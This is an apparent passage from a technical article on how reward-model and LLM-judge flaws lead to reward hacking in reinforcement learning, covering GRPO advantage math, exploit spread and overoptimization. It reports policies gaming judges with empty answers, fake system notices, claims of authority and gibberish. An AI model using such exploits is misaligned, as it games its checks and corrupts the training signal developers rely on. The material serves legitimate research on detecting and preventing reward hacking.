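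Hong and colleagues found that, with the standard loss, the range of norms shifted when the reward model read unfamiliar prompts and responses. Its rankings also got worse, judged by their agreement with those of a stronger reward model. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.705 on new prompts answered by familiar language models, and 0.587 when the answers also came from unfamiliar language models. One training-time remedy, a penalty on the average score in each batch, narrowed the spread of norms and improved agreement on all four of their test sets. A loss that pushed scores further apart than usual made the reward model less accurate.

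This is good evidence that norms matter, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause. The penalty acts on scores, so it may help in ways that have little to do with norms. Another variant that divided out the size of the scores during training did worse than the standard loss on every test set, so some of the information in the norm is evidently useful.

The direction of the hidden state also affects the score. Hong and colleagues computed the *effective rank* of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions they spread over. For a public 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with the standard loss, the effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on a separate benchmark, so the benchmark text produced hidden states in directions that were rare in the training data.

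The gradient formula suggests why this is risky. Each update to $w$ is a multiple of the difference between the two hidden states in a training pair. If the rest of the network stays fixed and the optimizer is plain gradient descent, $w$ never changes along a direction in which no training pair differs. It keeps its random initial component in that direction, which affects the score of any text whose hidden state also has a component there. In practice, training usually changes the whole network, so this argument doesn't apply exactly.

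### Reward models that agree only on familiar text

If chance has such an influence, reward models trained on the same data should disagree about new text. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a simple test of this, in which ten readout vectors were trained separately on the same preference data, on top of one frozen language model. All ten received identical hidden states, so any disagreement had to come from the readout vectors. On each of four groups of benchmark prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Constant offsets between the readouts did not explain this variance.

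Eisenstein and colleagues varied the language model as well. They pretrained five copies that differed only in their random seed, then turned each copy into five reward models with different seeds. They did this for several model sizes and tasks. On familiar data, the 25 reward models in a set were almost equally accurate. The largest models, for example, picked the better summary of a Reddit post 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

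The reward models then chose the best of 16 new responses to each prompt. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time. Near-ties between similar responses could explain that disagreement, but other reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that chose a response also tended to overrate it, while those from other runs gave it significantly lower scores. So a reward model seems to inherit some of its errors from the language model it is built on, before it is trained on any preferences.

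Christian and colleagues found something similar in public reward models. They compared two from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When scoring answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code. Across all ten reward models, the base model helped explain which ones ranked tokens similarly, even after accounting for benchmark rank.

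Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement to detect unfamiliar text. They rescale each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then compute

$$U(x,y) = \mathrm{std}\big(R_1(x,y), \dots, R_K(x,y)\big)$$

where $R_1$ to $R_K$ are reward models trained with different seeds or on different parts of the data. If two reward models give a response 1.5 and 1.3, $U$ is small. If they give it 1.5 and −4, $U$ is large, and the first score deserves little trust.

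In a controlled test, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on preferences from a third, larger one, whose scores served as the gold label for quality. For ordinary responses from the starting policy, disagreement between the two models was almost uncorrelated with quality (−0.05). The researchers then trained another policy to produce responses that the first reward model scored high and the second scored very low. For these responses, the correlation was −0.70. The first reward model gave the two sets similar scores, so its score alone would not have distinguished them.

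Part of that −0.70 comes from the search method itself. The second reward model roughly estimates the gold label, so searching for text to which it gives low scores tends to find bad text. Disagreement between reward models also doesn't reveal errors they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that every reward model in the group scored positively, even though it didn't answer the question.

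A single reward model can be trained to estimate its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that outputs a mean and a spread instead of one number. Its uncertainty measure was 48% to 110% higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on familiar chat data. A standard reward model outputs one number whether or not the text resembles its training data, so its output doesn't show how uncertain the score is.

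### Most unfamiliar text scores low

Disagreement shows that scores on unfamiliar text are unreliable, but they could be too low as easily as too high. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that a leading reward model gave optimized gibberish a mean score of +43.78, compared with +17.48 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.42 for random tokens.

Taken literally, a lead of 26.3 points means odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish to GPT-5's answer. No set of human comparisons could support such confidence. The reward model gives extremely high scores only to particular kinds of strange text, which someone has to search for. Random tokens, which are about as unfamiliar as text can be, scored 21 points below the real answers.

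The scores for one-token answers show a milder version of this pattern. Christian and colleagues scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary, which ranged in size from about 128,000 to 256,000. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. The smallest reward model's scores had a mean of −5.3 and a standard deviation of 1.4, but its top token, "LOVE", scored 4.6, about seven standard deviations above the mean.

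Much of that long tail makes sense, since "love" is a reasonable answer to the question, but some of it looks accidental. "Sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, scored 4.2. Christian and colleagues also found that the word was among a small group of tokens that scored well as both the best thing ever and the worst thing ever.

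Bukharin and colleagues tested how hard it is to find responses that a reward model overrates. In their controlled setting, an attempt succeeded if the reward model preferred the new response to another one but the gold label ranked the two the other way round. Answers to a different prompt never succeeded, and neither did answers rewritten in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose. A policy trained against the reward model for three times as long as was useful succeeded on about 8% of prompts, and its responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A policy trained specifically to find errors succeeded on more than 99%.

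The same search worked on three leading public reward models, and it found a different weakness in each:

| Reward model | Example of an overrated response | Success rate, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Has no punctuation | 79% |

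Neither of the two Nemotron models gave inflated scores to the responses that the other overrated, as expected if chance details of training determine which kinds of responses a model overrates.

An ordinary accuracy test will therefore tend to miss these regions. A set of a few thousand normal responses may contain no example of an error that affects one response in a million, however large the error is. In the mixture formula from the first section, the affected responses form a group with a mode weight $w$ close to zero and a mean far above the rest. These rare, very large errors give the reward error a heavy tail. Their effect on training depends on whether the policy ever produces a response from the group, or one close enough to it to score slightly better than usual.

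Luck may also affect whether a reward model has a dangerous region at all. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes early experiments in small simulated environments, where new agents learned from a finished reward model. Some did much better than the agents that had supplied the reward model's training data, but nearly as many did much worse and earned almost no true reward. The paper attributes the failures to falsely high rewards outside the training data, which became a problem when they exceeded every reward within it.

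### Two peaks without an exploit

Faria and Smith suspected that the Bradley–Terry loss itself can split scores into two groups before any policy has exploited the reward model. The *Llama 2* report gives clearer evidence that a training choice can do this. Meta's annotators had marked how much better the chosen response was, on a four-step scale, and the developers added this information to the loss as a margin $m$:

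$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

In the version with larger margins, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. A significantly better response therefore needs a lead of 8 points to reach the loss that a lead of 5 would give without a margin. The developers plotted the scores on their test set and saw what they call a "binary split pattern", which was stronger with the larger margins.

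The margin improved average accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% without one to 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. Meta later dropped it because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less once there was more data. Reward models from other developers may still use a margin, so it is worth checking how a model was trained before interpreting two peaks in its scores. A split caused by the margin does not indicate an exploit, but it could still be harmful, as the *Llama 2* report warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

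Passing scores through a sigmoid before displaying them can have the same effect. The sigmoid squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1, and the *Llama 2* report shows some of its scores this way. If the raw scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation above $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, the squeezed scores have two peaks, one towards each end, even though a histogram of the raw scores would have only one.

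A third harmless cause is that the loss allows a different constant to be added to all the scores for each prompt. If a reward model scores all answers to coding prompts around 8 and all answers to chat prompts around 2, a histogram of both together has two peaks, although the scores for any one prompt have only one. GRPO subtracts the mean score for each prompt, so these constants do not affect its updates, but they remain in the logged scores.

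In all three cases, the two peaks should already appear in the reference scores, because the peaks do not depend on anything the policy learned. A group that comes from the policy exploiting the reward model should be rare or absent there.

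## How training makes a rare flaw the policy's main output

A flaw in a grader affects training only after the policy writes a response that triggers it. Each update then makes the policy write that kind of response slightly more often and earn more reward for it. A pattern that starts in one response per thousand can spread to almost all responses within a few hundred steps, and for much of that time it is too rare to notice.

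### Discovery

Suppose a judge accepts a lone colon as the answer to 90% of problems, but the policy writes one only once in a million responses. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses, so it has only about a 7% chance of ever triggering this serious flaw in the judge.

The risk therefore depends on how often the policy produces the pattern before training against the judge begins (its *propensity*) and on the judge's false positive rate for that pattern. The product of these two rates is the *exposure*, the expected share of responses that are wrongly rewarded. If the policy produces a pattern in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it half the time, the exposure is 1%, or about 2.6 responses in each training step of 256.

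A reward model can make overrated responses easier for the policy to discover, because training can also reinforce responses that only resemble them and score slightly higher than others. With a yes-or-no judge, training has no such partial signal to follow before the first response receives a yes.

A shortcut can also spread early because it tends to accompany good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports how often each shortcut occurred in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. In the instruction-following runs, the odds of self-praise in successful responses were about half those in unsuccessful ones (an odds ratio of 0.53), and hacking began around step 478. For favoured words, the odds ratio was 1.09, and hacking began around step 116. A plausible reason is that rewarding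 real quality also makes a shortcut more common if it accompanies good responses and less common if it accompanies bad ones. Only six runs showed hacking, so the relationship is suggestive at best.

### What one accepted response is worth

Once the policy has written an exploit and the judge has accepted it, the size of the update depends on the other responses to the same prompt. Let $q$ be the share of a group of 8 that the judge accepts. The rewards are 1 and 0, so their mean is $q$. Each accepted response lies $1-q$ above the mean and each rejected one lies $q$ below it. The squared deviations add up to

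$$8q(1-q)^2 + 8(1-q)q^2 = 8q(1-q)$$

The usual estimate of a standard deviation from a sample divides this sum by 7, one less than the number of responses, and takes the square root. The advantage of an accepted response is then

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Some derivations, such as the one in *Goldilocks RL* (2026), use the population standard deviation, which divides by 8. That removes the factor of 7/8 and raises the largest possible value from 2.47 to 2.65, the figure in the first section's example.

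| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response | Sum over accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 3.74 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 | 3.24 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 2.47 |

An exploit gets an advantage of 2.47 when it is the only accepted response in its group, as on a hard prompt, and 0.54 when it is one of six, as on an easy prompt. Hard prompts do not get more total weight, however. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) derives that GRPO's total weight on a prompt is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the fraction of responses the judge accepts, so the weight is largest when the judge accepts half. The exploit gets a larger share of the weight on accepted responses when the prompt is hard. It gets all of that weight on the hard prompt but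 only one-sixth on the easy one, where the rest goes to five other responses that are probably real solutions.

Dividing by the standard deviation increases this disparity but does not create it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO, whose advantage is just the reward minus the group mean. An exploit would then have an advantage of 0.875 if it were the only response accepted and 0.25 if it were one of six, a ratio of 3.5 instead of 4.6.

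### One extreme score from a reward model

As the first section's example showed, normalization keeps an outlier's advantage from growing in proportion to its score. To find the limit, let one of $G$ responses score $M$, so large that the differences among the others are negligible and their scores can count as 0. The mean is $M/G$, the outlier lies $M(G-1)/G$ above it, and the standard deviation is $M/\sqrt{G}$. The $M$ cancels:

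$$A_{\max} = \frac{G-1}{\sqrt{G}}$$

For a group of 8, this advantage is 2.47, the highest any response in the group can have and the same as when a judge accepts only one of the eight. In a group of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the limit is 7.9.

The cost falls on the other seven responses. Suppose they score −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only the eighth score changes:

| Eighth score | Advantage of the eighth | Advantage of the response scoring 3 | Advantage of the response scoring −3 |
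|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.43 | 1.02 | −1.43 |
| 40 | 2.45 | −0.14 | −0.56 |
| 400 | 2.47 | −0.33 | −0.37 |

Training reinforces the response that scored 3 in the first row, but makes the same response less probable in the second. In the third row, the best and worst ordinary responses have almost the same advantage, so the prompt only trains the policy to write more of the outlier. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of group-relative training, because one unsupported reward changes the advantages of all the other responses.

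The limit also reduces the effect of extreme scores. RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other seven scores without rescaling the difference, would give the outlier in the last row an advantage of 400. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RLOO was more vulnerable to hacking than GRPO in models of both 2 and 8 billion parameters. The paper attributes GRPO's resistance to its normalization, which dilutes extreme rewards and slows both learning and exploitation. However, GRPO still gives an outlier the largest advantage possible in the group.

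### Steady growth that looks like a sudden jump

The spread of an exploit resembles the spread of a successful variant in a population. In *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary game theory, the growth rate of a strategy's share is its payoff minus the population's average payoff, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains. Let the exploit have share $w$ and earn $d$ more than everything else the policy writes. The average then lies $wd$ above the payoff of ordinary responses, the exploit's excess is $(1-w)d$, and

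$$\frac{dw}{dt} = k\,w(1-w)$$

where $k$ is proportional to $d$ and the learning rate. The solution is a logistic curve, in which the odds $w/(1-w)$ grow by the same factor at every step. Suppose the exploit starts at 0.1% of responses and its odds grow by about 2% per step:

| Step | Share of responses | Expected number among 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2 |
| 200 | 5% | 13 |
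| 300 | 29% | 74 |
| 400 | 75% | 192 |
| 500 | 96% | 245 |

Someone who reads a few dozen samples at step 100 will probably see no exploits. Between steps 200 and 400, the share of exploits rises by 70 percentage points. Nothing happened around step 250 to cause this, though it looks that way. The log of the odds rises in a straight line throughout the run.

This model is simplified. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives replicator dynamics for the natural policy gradient in a simple choice between fixed options. The natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the output probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that the dynamics of ordinary gradient ascent only resemble replicator dynamics. With two options, growth under ordinary gradient ascent is proportional to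 $w^2(1-w)^2$. The climb from 0.1% to 1% then takes about eight times as long as the climb from 1% to 50%, so the quiet period is longer and the jump is sharper than under replicator dynamics. Language models are more complicated still, because an update for one prompt also affects the others.

Real runs show the same broad pattern. In the rubric experiments described above, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset of hacking in every hacked run but one. The exception was a bias towards a specific output format. When asked to produce each shortcut, the starting model succeeded in 66% of attempts for the format and at least 95% for the others. Its frequent failures with the format limited how quickly the policy could fill its output with it.

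### Why correct answers do not crowd out the exploit

A judge accepts nearly all correct answers and gives them the same reward as a successful exploit. The exploit can still have a higher average reward because the policy often fails to find the correct answer to a hard problem. If its attempts to solve a hard problem succeed one time in six and the judge accepts the exploit on 60% of problems, the average reward is about 0.17 for attempting a solution and 0.60 for using the exploit.

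Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make the competition precise. They divide responses into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), and follow $s$, the share of errors among accepted responses. Let $g_G$, $g_H$ and $g_N$ be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make each group more probable. Under idealized training with exact gradients and a judge that never rejects a correct response, $s$ grows exactly when

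$$(g_H - g_G)\cdot(g_G - g_N) + s\,\|g_H - g_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term depends on how learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones affects accepted errors. It is positive if this learning favours accepted errors even more than correct responses. If it works against the errors, the term is negative and can limit their growth. The second term is never negative and grows with $s$. It has little effect when errors make up 1% of accepted responses, but at 50%, only a strongly negative first term can stop the errors from growing. Exploitation can therefore lead to more exploitation, though Moya and colleagues caution that this growth may not continue because the directions also change during training.

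The acceptance rate can rise throughout training, as in the first section's yes/no example. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that repeated rounds of GRPO with yes/no rewards and a KL penalty raise the probability of success above its starting value, where "success" means whatever the verifier accepts.

### Predicting which flaw comes first

A typical judge has several flaws, and its false positive rates on fixed strings do not show which one a policy will find. Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure shows this. They measured seven judges' false positive rates on the 14 patterns described earlier, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against those judges on maths problems.

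The starting model produced the patterns far too rarely for such a test. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted every match would wrongly reward fewer than 0.03 responses per step of 256. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the policy's propensities by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern replaced 0.3% of the answers in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. The judges' false positive rates stayed the same, so a change in which pattern won had to come from the policy.

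The 36 main runs each lasted 300 steps and had no KL penalty. In 24 runs, four judges each graded the three versions on an easy and a hard set of problems. Nine more paired the three versions with three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs used a policy with no seeded patterns. A rule-based checker hidden from the policy supplied the gold labels. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers with that pattern had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

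The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 24 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, that pattern had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest propensity. False positive rates were more useful for predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all, which is easier than predicting which one it would exploit first. When one exploited and one unexploited pattern were drawn at random from the 24 runs, the exploited one had the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher false positive rate 93.7% of the time.

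In the main runs, the seeded patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning answers. Six additional runs each seeded only two patterns, which together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the answers. Lyu and colleagues chose these pairs so that exposure and one of its two factors would rank the two patterns differently. The table shows the first of the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Expected wrong rewards per step | Exploited from step |
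|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| | Empty claim of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty claim of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. With the same judge, the empty claim of a proof came first when it was more common but not when it was rare.

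Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Each winning pattern in the main runs had received between 234 and 804 rewards before its exploitation became measurable, so patterns that received rewards faster appeared sooner. The fitted curve puts the onset at about step 138 for 2 wrong rewards per step and at about step 68 for 4. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions in advance for ten later runs. The predicted pattern won in nine of them, each time within the predicted window.

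### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

All 12 exploited runs used the hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. The seeded runs included 21 on hard problems and 12 on easy ones. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. The formula above gives an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones.

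The judge also rejects some instances of a pattern, so on average training makes the pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the other attempts in the group. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems. This rate is about 40 percentage points above a typical acceptance rate on hard problems, but no higher than the rate on easy ones, where training would make the pattern rarer or not change how common it is. When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with a score that subtracts the policy's starting acceptance rate, the 97.4% rose to 99.3%, mostly because of the easy problems.

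This cannot be the whole explanation. At a 4% dose, one pattern on the easy problems started with 9.4 expected wrong rewards per step, which is possible only if the judge accepts the pattern most of the time. It still did not spread within 300 steps. The smaller advantage probably slowed it down. The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, and nobody has repeated the training with hard and easy problems from a single source.

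### Takeovers and patches

A later exploit can replace the first if the judge accepts it more often. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the judge accepted about 21% of responses at the start, so both patterns were well above average. As "{" became more common in the groups, the average rose towards 69%, the acceptance rate for "{". By then a pattern with a 60% rate would have been becoming less common, but "Thought process:", at 86%, was still above average. It became measurable ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by step 300.

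The same thing happened in two of the other low-dose runs, and in two main runs the policy also exploited a second pattern. In every case, the later pattern had the higher false positive rate. Exposure predicts which exploit comes first, but the judge's false positive rates matter more later, provided the policy still samples the alternative. In the first run in the table above, the empty claim of a proof had a higher false positive rate than the dominant pattern, but the policy had stopped writing it, so the dominant pattern did not change.

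A takeover also makes honest attempts rarer, because the judge accepts the exploit most of the time, while honest attempts at hard problems mostly fail.

Blocking a single pattern has a limited effect. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern automatically rejected. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, which had not won originally, and the same pattern won again. In the other two, they blocked the original winner, and the policy exploited a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. The pattern with the highest exposure became the new winner in one of these two runs. In the other, the pattern with the highest exposure was a fake system notice, which stayed rare. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for an average response.

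### Exploits that arise without seeding

The main weakness of these experiments is the seeding. The three control runs, whose policy had no seeded patterns, showed no exploitation within 300 steps, while the three matching seeded runs all did. This is good evidence that propensity matters, but it leaves open how exploits arise naturally. Extrapolating the fitted relationship between exposure and onset down to the natural propensities suggests that the control policy would have needed roughly 10,000 steps to start exploiting, but this is a long extrapolation. The study also covers just one small policy and maths problems with integer answers.

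Exploitation also occurs without seeding. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, starting from a base model. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B gave a second opinion on answers the checker rejected. After about 450 iterations the training reward surged, but the gold-label reward assigned by GPT-4o did not rise with it and later fell steeply. No exploitation appeared when the second opinion came from the model that R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was fine-tuned from, even though that model also accepted many bad answers. They guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit it. The seeded runs suggest another reason. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original model on only 13%, so the same policy had much lower exposure to that flaw with the original model as judge.

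The run in which Zhao and colleagues discovered master keys also involved no seeding. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model than the judges in the two studies above. Response length fell to fewer than 30 tokens. If ordinary solutions average 400 tokens and a bare opener takes 3, the mean falls below 30 only when openers make up more than 93% of responses. KL divergence also surged, which is consistent with such a takeover. A response type that goes from 0.1% to 98% of the output adds about 6.7 to the divergence, compared with 3.7 in the first section's example, so the divergence rises more when the pattern that takes over was initially rare. This was only one run, so it does not show how often such collapses happen.

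In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a policy of 0.5 billion parameters for 500 steps against a Qwen3-30B judge, with ten random seeds on each of two sets of maths problems. Each run produced 8,000 responses, and a run counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. On MATH, the harder set, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, compared with 3 of 10 on GSM8K. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty strings.

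The threshold of 200 false positives is only 2.5% of the responses, so runs labeled "collapsed" can differ widely. Two of the three collapsed GSM8K runs had 236 and 275 false positives. The third had 5,629, and by the end its responses averaged zero words. Another seed with the same settings as the third had 25. With only 16 responses per step, much may depend on when the policy first happens to write an empty answer.

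Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to reject strings that had fooled it and similar models. With this hardened judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed, and accepted empty strings fell from 11,594 to 74. Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42 on MATH and from 665 to 27 on GSM8K. In two MATH runs, responses still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average, and one GSM8K run again ended at zero. Short responses therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the judge is rewarding them.

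A larger policy seemed to exploit the original judge less, though its typical run was hardly different. In three runs on MATH, a policy of 7 billion parameters had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, none enough to count as a collapse. The median for the small policy was 168. Li and colleagues point out that the larger policy solved more of the problems, which by the advantage formula would also give each accepted exploit a smaller advantage. The larger policy had no extreme runs, but three seeds are too few to rule them out. If half of all its runs collapsed, three runs would still all avoid collapse one time in eight.

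Whether training collapsed depended on whether the small policy tended to write the kind of text its judge wrongly accepted. With General-Verifier as the judge, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 responses in each were false positives. The policy often wrote truncated solutions with no final answer, and the judge supplied the missing answer in its own reasoning and then accepted the response. Training with Omni-Judge did not collapse, even without hardening. That judge had a known weakness to text that imitates chat markers, but the policy never produced the strings that triggered it.

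## How a separate high-score group differs from gradual overoptimization

In the runs that collapsed, the policy converged on one kind of response that its judge wrongly accepted. In *gradual overoptimization*, a slower failure that researchers had already described, training first improves the responses and then makes them worse, while the proxy score keeps rising. The policy doesn't have to converge on one kind of response, so a reader may find nothing odd in any one sample.

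### A gold score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold score. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a policy against each proxy with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and separately with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

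The average gold score $R$ followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and starting policies, and $R$ is 0 for the starting policy. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much gold score the policy initially gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

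For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.48$, a KL divergence of 20 nats (natural-log units), and the gold score there is 1.79. At twice that distance it is 1.10. The top of the curve is very flat, and any divergence between 12 and 30 nats gives a gold score within 3% of the maximum. (For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$.)

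Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined more gently. A KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence and only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

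Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra proxy point still raises the gold score by half a point on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond a certain length. They also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can manipulate the grader, and they mention abrupt "phase changes" as one way the curves could fail.

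More preference data postpones the trouble, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The gold gain that a policy could achieve grew roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 10.3 to 12.6, and its square root by only 11%. The theory behind this formula assumes that the gold scores of possible responses are normally distributed.

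### The same pattern with a rubric judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed the rise and fall with a language-model judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini graded each response against a rubric. Every 20 steps, the same judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 questions from a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's grade was the gold score.

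Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. If the judge were only more lenient by a fixed amount, the gap would stay constant, so leniency of that kind cannot explain why one score fell as the other rose. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

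The averages moved gradually, but the responses became very uniform. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On the science questions, every late response reached the length limit. This resembles a takeover by one kind of response, except that it took hundreds of steps and the responses still addressed the question. Nearly all settings had only one run, so we can't learn much from the study about how much the timing varies.

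### Two ways to gain one point

The average score does not reliably distinguish gradual overoptimization from a separate high-score group. Suppose a reward model's scores start out normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One policy raises the score of every response by 1 point. Another leaves 95% of its responses unchanged and replaces the rest with responses that score exactly 20. Both policies raise the mean by 1.

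| | Before | Every response up by 1 | 5% of responses at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 2.28 | 1.62 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 3.33 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 4.47 |

The median barely moves in the second case, because replacing 5% of the responses with top-scoring ones shifts the middle of the list only slightly. The 99th percentile jumps to 20. Someone who reads only 20 responses has a 36% chance of seeing none of the overrated ones.

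Once the group makes up more than half of all responses, the median jumps to 20 as well, and the 99th percentile no longer changes. Comparing the two statistics is therefore most useful while the group is still small and there is time to intervene.

### What a small group costs in KL divergence

A KL penalty should discourage large changes to the policy, but moving a small share of its output is cheap. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of response with probability $q$, and the trained policy writes it with probability $a$ and is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is

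$$D = a\log\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

If a kind of response grows from one in a million to 1% of the output, the first term is $0.01 \times \log(10{,}000) = 0.092$ and the second is $-0.010$, so the total is about 0.08 nats. This is much smaller than the 20 nats at the peak in the example above, even though the response has become 10,000 times as common.

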